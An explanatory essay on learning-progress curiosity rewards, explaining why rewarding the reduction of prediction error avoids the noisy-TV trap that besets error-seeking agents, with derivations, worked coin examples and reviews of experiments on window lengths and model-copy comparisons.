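# Why learning-progress signals lose interest in unlearnable noise, and where the argument fails

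## From rewarding error to rewarding the reduction of error

Learning progress is the rate at which a learner gets better at something. Several theories of curiosity, some about artificial learners and some about children and adults, treat it as a reward, so the learner goes where it is improving and moves on when the improvement stops. One of the main arguments for these theories is that such a learner should lose interest in television static fairly soon, because nobody gets better at predicting it. A learner rewarded for finding surprises can end up watching static forever, since it never stops being surprising.

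### Errors that learning can remove, and errors it cannot

The learner in these theories has two parts, a predictor and a controller. The predictor, which engineers often call a world model, predicts what will follow from the current situation and an action. The controller picks the action, and so determines what the learner observes. The prediction error is the difference between the prediction and the outcome, and the predictor trains on every outcome to reduce it. The controller usually comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers call a reward intrinsic when it comes from the learner's own internal processes rather than from a game score or a finished task.

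Practice can remove only part of the prediction error. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, a beginner who guesses at random has an error rate of 0.5. Someone who has watched the coin for a while calls heads every time and has an error rate of 0.1, which further watching can't lower. So 0.1 of the beginner's error is irreducible, and the remaining 0.4 is reducible. The irreducible part is also called the noise floor. Many papers call the irreducible part aleatoric and the reducible part epistemic.

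Whether prediction error is irreducible depends on the predictor's information and computing power. An engineer with access to a traffic light's timer can tell when the light will change, while someone who can't see the timer is left with some uncertainty. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives the example of the digits of pi. A very short program generates all of them, but they are noise to a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited run of earlier digits, because it can predict the next one no better than chance. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) also defines the noise floor relative to the predictor. For an ideal predictor, the floor is pure randomness in the world. For an actual network with finite capacity and training, it is the error of the best model the network will ever reach, which also includes error from whatever that network cannot learn.

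### Why rewarding error fails

The obvious way to make a machine curious is to reward its controller for prediction errors, as Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then in Munich, proposed in 1990. The idea was that errors would show which situations the predictor hadn't learned yet. The controller would steer towards those situations, the predictor would train on them, and the errors would shrink, along with the reward. The controller would then get "bored" and look for something else. In a fully predictable world, with a predictor good enough to learn it, this would take the learner through everything it didn't yet know.

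Randomness breaks the cycle at the step where the errors shrink. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the reward as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. If the predictor is perfect, its average surprisal equals the entropy of the event, a measure of its randomness. A fair coin then yields an average reward of 1 bit per toss for ever, the bent coin about 0.47 bits, and a certain event nothing. An agent that maximises this reward will seek out the most random thing within reach, and a better model won't prevent this, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. The paper adds that true randomness isn't necessary, since a poor learning algorithm, too simple a class of models or a partial view of the scene can have the same effect.

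An agent that seeks prediction errors gets stuck on a source of endless unpredictable observations. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the usual example of a television showing white noise.

### Schmidhuber's change of reward

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that if the reward is raw error, as in the earlier scheme, a controller in a non-deterministic environment will settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable. It will collect reward there even though the model can't be expected to improve. He also raised a problem that gets less attention, which is that rewarding raw error gives the learner no reason to start with regularities that are easy to learn rather than hard ones. He thought both problems called for an estimate of what further learning would achieve.

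His solution was a second network, the confidence module, which learns how large the predictor's error is likely to be in a given situation. After each observation the module revises its estimate, and the controller's reward is the change. If the expected error falls, the controller gains by that amount, and if it rises, the controller loses. (Progress that can go negative in this way is signed progress.) Bhaskara and Wang write the two ideas in a simplified form that makes them easy to compare:

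- reward for error: *r* = *e*(before)
- reward for progress: *r* = *e*(before) − *e*(after)

Here *e*(before) is the predictor's initial error on an observation, and *e*(after) is its error on the same observation after one training step. The subtraction is meant to remove the part of the error that training does not change.

Schmidhuber later acknowledged that the 1990 scheme "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. He explains that he changed it because a system that seeks out errors will concentrate on places where they stay high, whether because of randomness or because of its predictor's computational limits. He adds that under the new principle, unlike under an error reward, an agent in a dark room, which soon predicts everything, and an agent in front of a white-noise screen, which predicts nothing, should be equally bored,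 since neither has anything left to learn.

In 1991 the evidence for rewarding progress was one small experiment. An agent moved about a two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly deterministic and partly random. Schmidhuber scored its predictor only on the deterministic reactions, and the error fell up to 10 times faster with the progress reward than with random exploration. He attributes the difference to the time random exploration wasted on states where no improvement was possible. The result supports progress as a guide to exploration, but he did not compare it with his own earlier system, which rewarded error, so his claim that progress is the better guide still rested on argument alone.

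### A hypothesis about brains

Sixteen years later, Kaplan and Oudeyer (2007) applied the idea to people in *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*. They start with an eight-month-old who pushes a toy car around, bangs it on the floor for a while, loses interest, then notices an old magazine and starts tearing it up. To explain why he switches, they propose that an activity is intrinsically motivating to the extent that the child can expect prediction error to decrease. Such a drive would steer an infant away from both what is already predictable and what is hopelessly unpredictable.

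Kaplan and Oudeyer also hypothesise that tonic dopamine, the brain chemical's slowly varying background level rather than its short bursts, carries the progress signal, and that small circuits in the cortex compute it by predicting both the world and their own errors. Their support comes from a computational model and from robots, whose behaviour developed in organised sequences of increasing complexity. This shows that a progress reward can produce roughly the right pattern of development, but not that children have such a reward. Kaplan and Oudeyer noted that neuroscience had no experiments on intrinsically motivated behaviour, so they used research on exploration instead.

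Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, state the current form of the learning-progress hypothesis, which holds that curiosity about a task is proportional to the estimated rate of change of competence at it. They concede that there is no agreed way to compute that rate, and they list several quite different algorithms that would qualify. Any test of the hypothesis is therefore also a test of a particular way of measuring progress.

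### Progress at predicting and progress at doing

"Competence" in that formula can mean accuracy of prediction, which is how Schmidhuber began, or success at reaching goals. The two often rise together, but not always. A beginner at archery may correctly predict that every arrow will fall short, which leaves no prediction error to reduce, even though the beginner still has nearly all of the skill to learn. A reward for progress in prediction would then give the beginner no reason to keep practising. If the reward were for progress at reaching the goal, they would have a reason to continue as long as their aim improved. Success at the goal is also the natural measure in an example Schmidhuber gives from learning to juggle three balls. He kept them up for one second, then two, then four, and noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress.

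Noise threatens both versions. Goals that succeed only by luck pose the same problem for competence as static does for prediction. Noise can also trap a learner that chooses tasks of intermediate difficulty. Ten and colleagues describe a learner that has to predict the colour of a display that switches at random between black and white. Its accuracy stays intermediate, so a learner that prefers intermediate competence will stay with the task and learn nothing. A learner that follows the change in competence avoids this, because its competence at the task doesn't change.

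### Back to error, and a television in a maze

Even so, one of the best-known curiosity systems of the 2010s went back to rewarding error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) illustrated the problem with an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze and stays curious forever about motion that doesn't affect it. They knew that rewarding learning progress had been proposed as a remedy, but set it aside because, they wrote, there were "no known computationally feasible mechanisms for measuring learning progress".

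They avoided this problem by changing what the agent predicts. They trained a network to identify which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. To do this, the network has to represent whatever the action affects, and training doesn't reward it for representing anything else. Prediction errors measured on the network's internal representation of the scene should therefore not depend on the leaves.

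Burda, Pathak and colleagues then tested the approach in a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, because they had seen no trouble from randomness in the video games they ran. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent with only this reward did not find the goal in any trial. An agent with an added reward for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

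Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) likens this to handing the agent a remote control. This defeats the 2017 method because its network can ignore a screen that flickers regardless of what the agent does, but not one that changes unpredictably as a result of the agent's actions. Learning slowed drastically, both with these learned features and with features from a fixed random network. Some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently when the run was long enough, though the maze still offered a real reward to draw them away from the television. The experiment is good evidence that noise can distract agents rewarded for prediction error, but it doesn't show whether rewarding progress would solve the problem,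 because no progress-rewarded agent was tested in the maze.

The 2017 remark about feasibility was too sweeping if taken literally, since Schmidhuber's agent had run on a progress measure in 1991. It makes more sense as a remark about large networks that learn from images. Researchers have since built other progress measures. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) uses progress to switch between whole tasks. It cites CURIOUS, a system by Colas and colleagues that chooses which group of goals to practise by the size of recent progress on each. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate the noise floor and reward the agent only for error above it. However, they tested this in a deliberately minimal grid world, which is far simpler than a maze seen through a camera.

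### Four activities

To compare the two rewards, suppose a learner can practise any of four guessing activities, one trial at a time. An activity's error rate is the chance that the next guess will be wrong, and it changes only when the learner practises that activity.

| Activity | Error rate at the start | Change per trial | Error rate after 100 trials | Trials needed to reach 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
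| Mastered | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | never |
| Learnable | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0 | 100 |
| Slow | 0.5 | −0.0001 | 0.49 | 5,000 |

Suppose a learner knows the true error rates and always chooses the activity with the highest one. At the start, the coin, the learnable activity and the slow activity all have an error rate of 0.5. One trial lowers the rate to 0.495 for the learnable activity and to 0.4999 for the slow one. The learner therefore drops each of them as soon as it starts to learn, and from then on it tosses the coin forever, because the coin's error rate stays at 0.5.

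If the learner is instead rewarded for the fall in error, and again knows the true rates, the learnable activity earns it 0.005 per trial, fifty times as much as the slow one, and the coin earns it nothing. The learner masters the learnable activity in 100 trials, spends the next 5,000 on the slow one, and never chooses the coin.

That second account depends entirely on the learner knowing the error rates, but an actual learner sees only a run of right and wrong guesses. On the first trial, it has an even chance of being wrong on the coin, the learnable activity and the slow activity. After 100 trials of practice on each, its chance of being wrong on the slow activity is 0.49, which is still almost impossible to tell apart from the coin's 0.5.

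## Why progress on pure noise falls to zero

This section still assumes that the learner knows its true error rates, because the central argument is short when it uses expected errors. Randomness adds the same amount to the learner's expected error before and after practice, so subtracting one error from the other removes that amount. Most of the difficulties arise when the learner has to rely on measured errors.

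### Subtracting the noise

The error rate is too coarse for this argument. A learner who believes the bent coin lands heads 60% of the time and one who believes 90% will both call heads on every flip and be wrong one time in ten, although only the second is right about the coin. Log-loss, also called surprisal, distinguishes them. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A learner who gives heads a 90% probability has a loss of 0.105 nats when the coin lands heads and 2.303 nats when it lands tails.

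Write *p*(*x*) for the true probability of an outcome *x*, and *q*(*x*) for the probability the learner gives it. Three averages over the outcomes matter here:

- expected log-loss: *L*(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*)
- divergence of the model from the truth: *D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]
- entropy of the truth: *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*)

Adding the divergence to the entropy makes the ln *p*(*x*) terms cancel, and what remains is the expected loss:

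*L*(*q*) = *D*(*p*‖*q*) + *H*(*p*)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the learner has the probabilities exactly right and positive otherwise, so it is the reducible part of the error. The entropy is the noise floor because it doesn't depend on *q*, so the learner can't change it by changing its model.

Lopes, Lang and colleagues use this equation in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* to explain why a learner should track the change in its loss rather than the loss itself. The learner can estimate its loss, but it doesn't know the entropy. A loss of 0.5 nats could mean that it has learned everything about something fairly noisy or rather little about something orderly. So there is no good loss threshold below which a situation counts as known.

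Now let the learner practise, so that its model changes from *q*₁ to *q*₂. Its expected progress is

*L*(*q*₁) − *L*(*q*₂) = [*D*(*p*‖*q*₁) + *H*(*p*)] − [*D*(*p*‖*q*₂) + *H*(*p*)] = *D*(*p*‖*q*₁) − *D*(*p*‖*q*₂)

The entropy cancels out, whether it was small, as for a bent coin, or very large, as for a screen of static with thousands of pixels. Expected progress depends only on the reducible part of the loss. A learner that already has the right probabilities has no reducible loss left, so its expected progress can't be positive whatever it does next.

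The argument also holds for squared error, whose expected value is the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome, plus the variance of the outcome. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a learner that predicts 0.5 for the bent coin has an expected squared error of 0.25, and one that predicts 0.9 has 0.09. The outcome's variance, 0.09, is part of both errors, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

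### The most that a source can pay

So a learner that knows the odds earns no further reward. It might still earn a great deal while learning them, which would be nearly as bad, since an agent could spend years watching the television before losing interest. The stronger form of the argument puts a limit on the total reward the learner can earn from the noise.

Suppose the expected loss goes from *L*₀ at the start to *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on up to *L*ₙ. The learner's total reward is

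(*L*₀ − *L*₁) + (*L*₁ − *L*₂) + … + (*L*ₙ₋₁ − *L*ₙ) = *L*₀ − *L*ₙ

The sum telescopes because each intermediate loss appears once with a minus and once with a plus, leaving only *L*₀ − *L*ₙ. Since *L*ₙ can't go below the entropy, the total can't exceed *L*₀ − *H*(*p*), which is the divergence of the learner's first model from the truth. A learner can therefore make progress on a source with fixed odds only by learning what it didn't know at the start, and no progress remains after that.

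Similarly, a walker who climbs from the valley to the summit gains the same height by any route, and going halfway down and up again adds nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews how engineers use this cancellation to stop agents from collecting reward by going in circles. In potential-based shaping, the engineer gives every situation a fixed score and adds the change in that score to the agent's reward. An agent that returns to where it began has the same score it started with, so the changes add up to zero. For a learner rewarded for progress, accuracy serves as the score.

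Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards, giving later ones less weight. The terms then no longer cancel exactly, but the total still can't exceed the same limit. A learner that deliberately forgot the odds to relearn them would get a negative reward for forgetting right away, and the positive reward for relearning would count for less because it came later.

This argument holds only for signed progress, where declines cancel improvements. If an agent is rewarded for every improvement but never penalized for a decline, it can keep earning reward from fluctuations that teach it nothing. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), a survey of intrinsic rewards, distinguishes learning progress from "amount of learning", which measures the size of a change regardless of its direction. It advises caution with amount of learning because an agent could earn reward for making its predictions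 worse.

Rewards based on information gain are also limited, for a somewhat different reason. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent that assigns a probability to every computable environment it might be in. The more it expects an exploratory action to change those probabilities, the more likely it is to explore. Its initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and they prove that its probability of exploring goes to zero. Information gain is never negative, so the limit comes from the agent's initial uncertainty rather than from gains and losses cancelling.

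### A bent coin, flip by flip

For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a learner that starts from even odds has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The lowest expected loss it can reach is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the most total reward the learner can get, however many times it flips the coin.

The total the learner earns doesn't depend on how its estimate for heads reaches 90%. If it first raises the estimate to 70%, its expected loss falls to 0.441 and it earns 0.252, which leaves 0.116 for the step from 70% to 90%. If it then overshoots to 99%, its expected loss rises to 0.470. It gives back 0.144, then earns that amount again when it returns to 90%.

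The total progress a learner can make on a source depends on how wrong its initial predictions are, not on how random the source is. A fair coin is noisier than the bent coin, but a learner that starts at even odds and stays there makes no progress on it. A learner that starts out believing the fair coin lands heads 90% of the time has an expected loss of 1.204 nats against a floor of 0.693, so it can reduce its loss by 0.511 nats. That is more than a learner starting at even odds can gain from the bent coin.

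A real learner isn't told the odds, so it has to estimate them from the flips it has seen. The obvious estimate is the raw frequency. But about 35% of ten-flip runs with the bent coin contain no tails, and after such a run the raw frequency would give tails a probability of zero. The learner's loss at the next tail would then be infinite. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) describes the usual fix, which is to add imaginary observations of every outcome. With one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, the learner starts from even odds, and after ten heads in a row it gives heads a probability of 11/12.

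They also give the rate at which the best such estimate approaches the truth. With *K* possible outcomes and *n* observations, its expected loss exceeds the floor by about (*K* − 1)/(2*n*) nats in the worst case. For a coin that is 1/(2*n*), which leads to these figures:

| Flips so far | Expected loss above the floor (nats) | Expected gain from ten more flips (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
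| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |

The formula is rough for short runs. For the bent coin and the learner with two imaginary flips, the exact excess after ten flips is 0.034, not 0.05. By then the learner has made, on average, about nine-tenths of all the progress it will ever make on the coin. After that, the gains shrink in proportion to 1/*n*², as Lopes and colleagues prove for learners of this kind.

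Progress shrinks because each new flip is a smaller share of the evidence. One more flip can change a frequency based on ten flips a lot, but it hardly changes one based on a thousand. Schmidhuber gives much the same account of his 1991 system. On noise, the predictor's targets varied wildly but didn't change the predictor much in the long run, and the second network could learn this.

So a learner rewarded for progress is interested in noise until it has learned the odds. This takes longer when there are more odds to learn. By the same formula, the learner needs about 1,000 spins of a loaded wheel with 101 slots to estimate its odds as well as it estimates a coin's after ten flips. Noise with many possible outcomes can therefore hold a learner's attention for quite a while, even if everything works as intended.

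Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, saw this pattern when a neural network predicted images of handwritten digits. One starting image, a 0, always led to the same image again. Another, a 1, led to a randomly chosen image of a digit from 2 to 9. Their progress reward, which they prove is linked to information gain, was positive for both at first and reached zero for both after about 150 steps. A rival method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error needed about 400 steps. Until then, it gave the random image a higher reward, which would have drawn an agent towards it. The experiment tracked the rewards and not an agent's choices, so it confirms that the progress reward falls to zero but doesn't show how an agent would respond.

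An agent with nothing left to learn about a signal's odds should have no interest in it from the start. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, sets up such a case with a tile that emits uniformly random signals next to the agents' starting point. Two agents that seek improbable observations stop exploring and watch the tile incessantly. An agent that seeks information gain explores normally, because watching the tile doesn't change its beliefs. The tile was designed to trap the other two agents, so the demonstration illustrates the theory but provides little evidence of how often such traps occur.

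Rewarding error above the noise floor is easy to confuse with rewarding progress, but on pure noise this reward fades more slowly. Bhaskara and Wang derive it by crediting each update with the improvement it brings on everything the agent has visited so far, not just on the latest observation. Without discounting, that sum also telescopes, but it leaves one term for every visit: the error at that visit minus the error at the end of training. For a coin scored by log-loss, these terms add up to about half the natural logarithm of the number of flips, *n*, plus a constant, according to a standard result that van der Hoeven and colleagues cite. The total grows without limit but very slowly, reaching about 7 nats after a million flips. The reward per flip still goes to zero, but as 1/*n* rather than 1/*n*². After 100 flips it is 0.005 nats, a hundred times the progress reward, so an agent that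 follows it will take longer to leave the coin.

### Five premises

The mathematics above is undisputed, but there is disagreement about whether it applies to a learner that has only a record of its own errors. Five things must be true for it to apply.

1. The noise floor is constant. The entropy cancels only if it is the same in both errors. If the static on a television grows fainter, the viewer's prediction errors shrink without any learning.

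2. The errors compared come from the same mix of situations. Suppose a learner already knows the odds of the bent coin and of a fair one, and pools its losses on the two into one average. If it flips only the fair coin at first and only the bent coin later, the average falls from 0.693 to 0.325. That is a drop of 0.368 nats, exactly what a beginner earns by learning the bent coin from scratch, and this learner has learned nothing.

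3. The measured change equals the expected change. For a learner that knows the bent coin's odds, a head costs 0.105 nats and a tail 2.303, so one extra tail in a short run can swamp any real improvement. Lopes and colleagues therefore add a margin to their progress estimate that depends on how much the individual losses vary.

4. The learner measures its errors on outcomes it has not trained on. After a tail, a learner usually gives tails a little more probability, so it would do better on that same flip if it could predict it again. The improvement is real for that flip but worthless for the next one.

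5. No progress now means nothing to learn later. A learner that gives up on whatever has stopped improving assumes that its recent past is a fair guide to its future.

To test the model on outcomes it was not trained on, Lopes and colleagues leave out each recorded outcome in turn, fit the model to all the others and score it on the one they left out. The average of those scores estimates the model's error on new data. They compute this average once with the full record and once without the most recent observations (the last ten, in their experiments), and use the difference as their estimate of progress. This works well in a small world with a table of counts. With a large neural network, it would mean retraining the model once for every observation, which is hardly practical.

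The assumption about the future can fail even when the learner measures its progress perfectly. Lopes and colleagues mention a household robot that can't learn to repair a cupboard until it understands the basics of handling tools. Before then, its progress on cupboards is zero, so an accurate signal will lead it to do something else. Switching tasks is the right choice at that stage, and becomes a mistake only if the robot never tries a cupboard again. Schmidhuber allows for this when he writes that the learner gets bored by things that will apparently remain incompressible, "given the experience so far".

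### Mastery and noise earn the same

A learner can't tell from the reward alone why its progress is zero. Schmidhuber's dark room and white-noise screen are equally boring, and the two rewards in Hou and colleagues' experiment ended at the same level, although the network could predict one image perfectly and the other hardly at all. This happens because the subtraction removes the noise floor, which is the only remaining difference between a mastered activity and a random one whose odds the learner knows.

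The difference between a mastered activity and an unlearnable one need not matter when choosing what to practise next. A learner should choose the activity that will improve it most in the time available, and neither of these will improve it at all. In the four-activity example, the learner was therefore right to avoid both the mastered activity and the fair coin.

Other decisions do depend on the difference. Someone betting on an activity needs to know how often the predictions will be wrong, which progress doesn't measure. A high error that has stopped falling can also be a reason to look for better information. Someone who can't predict a traffic light would benefit from seeing its timer, while someone who already predicts it perfectly would not.

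The learner can recover part of what the subtraction removed by tracking the level of its error as well as the change. With a fixed set of possible outcomes, neither the divergence nor the entropy can be negative, so an expected log-loss near zero means that both are near zero and the activity is mastered. A loss that stays high and flat is harder to interpret. The activity may be noise, or it may be something the learner could still master after a long plateau or after acquiring a missing skill, and the learner can't tell which from the loss so far.

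## How the time window decides what counts as progress

In the guessing activities each measured error is 0 or 1, so the learner has to average over many trials to detect a fall of half a percentage point in the error rate. The simplest estimate of progress is the mean error over one window of *w* trials minus the mean error over the next window of *w* trials. The length of the window largely determines which activities seem to be improving.

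*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this estimate as a baseline for a large language model agent that practises goals written in plain language. For each goal, the agent records its recent attempts and compares the success rate in the newer half with the rate in the older half.

### How long the window has to be

Suppose the expected error falls by *s* on every trial. The midpoints of the two windows are *w* trials apart, so the two means should differ by *sw*, which is the signal. The noise comes from the scatter of single trials around their expected error, with standard deviation σ. The mean of *w* independent trials has variance σ²/*w*, and subtracting one mean from another adds their variances:

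- expected estimate: *sw*
- variance of the estimate: 2σ²/*w*

The standard error is the square root of that variance, σ√(2/*w*). For the signal to be *z* standard errors high, *sw* must equal *z*σ√(2/*w*), which gives

*w* = (√2 · *z*σ/*s*)^(2/3)

With *z* = 2 and σ = 0.5, the standard deviation for a guess that is equally likely to be right or wrong, the estimate for an improving activity is above zero about 98% of the time, compared with half the time for the fair coin. The learnable activity, whose error rate falls by 0.005 per trial, needs about 43 trials per window. Since the learner must fill both windows before it has an estimate, it detects the improvement after about 86 of the 100 trials needed to learn the activity. The slow activity improves by only 0.0001 per trial and needs about 585 trials per window, or 1,170 in all.

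These figures are based on constant trial noise, but guesses vary less as the error rate approaches zero. Accounting for this shortens the learnable activity's window to 40 trials and hardly changes the slow activity's window.

A learner can estimate the slope slightly more precisely from the same record by fitting a straight line through all the errors. This lowers the variance of the estimate by a quarter, so the learner would recognise the learnable activity after about 78 trials. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) note in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* that some existing methods use slopes fitted to recent results.

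### What a long window costs

Windows of 43 trials are far too short to detect progress on the slow activity. Its expected estimate is 0.0043, with a standard error of 0.108, so the estimate is above zero 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin. Windows of 585 trials would detect the progress, but long windows take longer to show that learning has stopped. The estimate stays positive on average for another 2*w* trials after the last improvement, until all the earlier errors have left the older window.

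With 43-trial windows, the estimate for the learnable activity peaks at 0.215. The expected estimate is still 0.19 twenty trials after the learner has mastered the activity, and it takes 86 trials to reach zero. A learner that follows the estimate may spend much of that time practising something it already does perfectly. A learner can also stay with the bent coin after its predictions have stopped improving. When a beginner stops guessing at random and starts calling heads every time, the error rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and can go no lower, but the drop continues to affect the estimate for up to 2*w* more flips.

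| Trials per window | Standard error | Expected estimate, learnable | Expected estimate, slow | Trials before the first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 20 |
| 43 | 0.108 | 0.215 | 0.0043 | 86 |
| 585 | 0.029 | 0.043, long after mastery | 0.0585 | 1,170 |

With 585-trial windows, the learner gets its first progress estimate for the learnable activity 1,070 trials after mastering it. That estimate still shows progress because the older window includes the early mistakes. The learner must also toss the fair coin 1,170 times before it has any estimate for the coin.

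So no single window suits all four activities. The learner can't choose the right window for each activity either, because the formula for *w* contains *s*, the rate of improvement that the learner has to estimate.

Averaging every error since the start is the extreme case of a long window. *Learning Curve Theory (2021)* recommends this for plotting many learning curves because it gives a much better signal-to-noise ratio. It also warns that when errors fall quickly, the running average falls more slowly than they do. For the learnable activity, the running average is 0.125 after 200 trials and 0.0625 after 400, although the learner has made no mistakes since trial 100. A learner that treated this decline as progress would never completely lose interest in the activity.

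Real learning curves also bend, which makes long comparisons misleading even without noise. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, worked out the cost for an agent that learns to obtain items in the video game Minecraft. They measure the success rate at two moments, Δ*t* apart, from *n* attempts each time. If μ″ is the curvature of the learning curve, the expected squared error of the estimated slope is approximately

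2σ²/(*n*Δ*t*²) + ¼μ″²Δ*t*²

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the gap widens. The second grows with the gap, because the average slope over a longer period differs more from the current slope. The best gap is (8σ²/(*n*μ″²))^(1/4), so with sixteen times as many attempts it would be half as long. If the curve is perfectly straight, a longer gap is always better. Ten and colleagues see much the same trade-off in people, whose performance is noisy enough to make short comparisons unreliable, while long ones take too much data and time.

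### Averages that fade

In practice, Kanitscheider and colleagues use exponentially weighted averages rather than comparing two separate moments. These averages move a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result, so old results gradually count for less. A fast average follows the agent's success rate on each task, a slow one follows the fast one, and the difference between them is the progress estimate. This requires storing only two numbers per task. The difference grows when success starts to climb, levels off while it climbs steadily, and returns to zero once it stops.

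Fading averages still need a longer memory when learning is slower. If progress is steady, an activity that improves fifty times more slowly needs a memory about 13.6 times as long, the same ratio as for the two windows. The estimate also lags, as Kanitscheider and colleagues acknowledge. They compensate by stretching the low end of the success scale before taking the difference. A rise from 10% to 20% then counts about eight times as much as a rise from 60% to 70%, which shifts practice towards tasks the agent is just beginning to learn.

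With this curriculum, the agent learned to obtain 82 of 107 items at least 5% of the time, compared with about 70 when it practised all items equally with the same kind of exploration bonus. Kanitscheider and colleagues plot only one run per method, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they say results varied little between runs. They report results for only one memory length, 1,250 training steps, so the experiment supports using progress to choose tasks but gives little evidence about how long the memory should be.

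Both sides of the comparison need smoothing. *TransCurriculum (2026)*, a training method for walking robots, subtracts a fading average of past rewards in a region of tasks from the reward in the current episode, which keeps all its noise. A learner that did this with single guesses would need an average that lagged 200 trials behind for its signal on the learnable activity to reach two standard errors. That is twice as long as the activity takes to learn. The problem is probably milder for robots, because their reward already averages over a whole episode.

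### Comparing the model with an older copy

Another approach keeps an older copy of the predictor and compares its error with the current copy's error on the same outcome. For example, if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the older copy might predict 0.6 for a fair coin and the current one 0.5. With squared error, the current copy does worse by 0.09 when the coin lands heads and better by 0.11 when it lands tails, an average gain of 0.01. Once both copies predict 0.5, the difference is zero on every toss. The two-window estimate never settles at zero, because its two averages come from different tosses.

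*Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017) compares the current model with a copy from *k* updates earlier, so the age of the copy sets the length of the window. The reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to what happened, minus the log-probability from the older model. As the model converges, the two models become nearly identical and the reward approaches zero.

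They tried *k* = 1 and *k* = 10, with ten runs per task. On simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole, the longer comparison (*k* = 10) did much worse. On Atari games the choice made almost no difference, and they could not explain why. In one control task, getting a car out of a valley, the model converged so early that the progress reward was exactly zero and did not help the agent find the way out.

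Rewarding raw surprisal worked better overall than rewarding progress. This is weak evidence against the noise argument, because the control tasks were deterministic and so had nothing random to trap the agent. The Atari games had some randomness, since each action repeated for a random number of frames, but they had nothing comparable to a noisy television.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, argue that the usual comparisons span too little time. An agent that compares its model with a very recent copy may give up on things that are hard but learnable. Comparing with the model from *k* updates ago also requires storing *k* old models, which they found impractical for *k* above three. So they keep one older copy and move it 0.05% of the way towards the current model at each update. This makes the copy a blend of past models, in which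 each model's share halves about every 1,400 updates. Memory use stays the same however slowly the copy moves.

The test placed an agent at the centre of a virtual room, where it could turn to look at one of four quadrants at a time. In the mixed room, the quadrants held a motionless sphere, one moving back and forth, one moving at random, and one or two spheres with an animal-like behaviour such as chasing or peekaboo. The noisy room had three randomly moving spheres and one animal-like behaviour. The animal-like behaviour had eight versions, some partly random. The agent received the objects' coordinates rather than camera images, and its only task was to learn to predict their movements.

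| Reward | Performance relative to random looking, mixed room | Same, noisy room | Indifferent | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress against the slow copy | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress over one update | 2.2 | 2.46 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Raw prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

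Performance here is the inverse of the final prediction loss on separate test cases, so higher is better. Kim and colleagues call an agent indifferent if, in the mixed room, it divides its attention between animal-like and other spheres about as a randomly turning agent would. They call it fixated if, in the noisy room, it gives the animal-like spheres clearly less attention than a randomly turning agent would.

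Neither progress reward made the agent fixate on noise, but progress over one update was usually too small to guide it. When progress was measured against the slow copy, the agent turned to the animal-like spheres early and paid them less attention as its predictions became accurate. This is what the argument about windows predicts, and it is much better evidence for rewarding progress in the presence of noise than Achiam and Sastry's tasks provide.

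The size of the advantage is less certain. The scores have standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29 for the slow copy, and the performance plots use the best five of ten runs. The two progress rewards also differed in how far back they compared models and in whether they blended past models, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the longer comparison alone.

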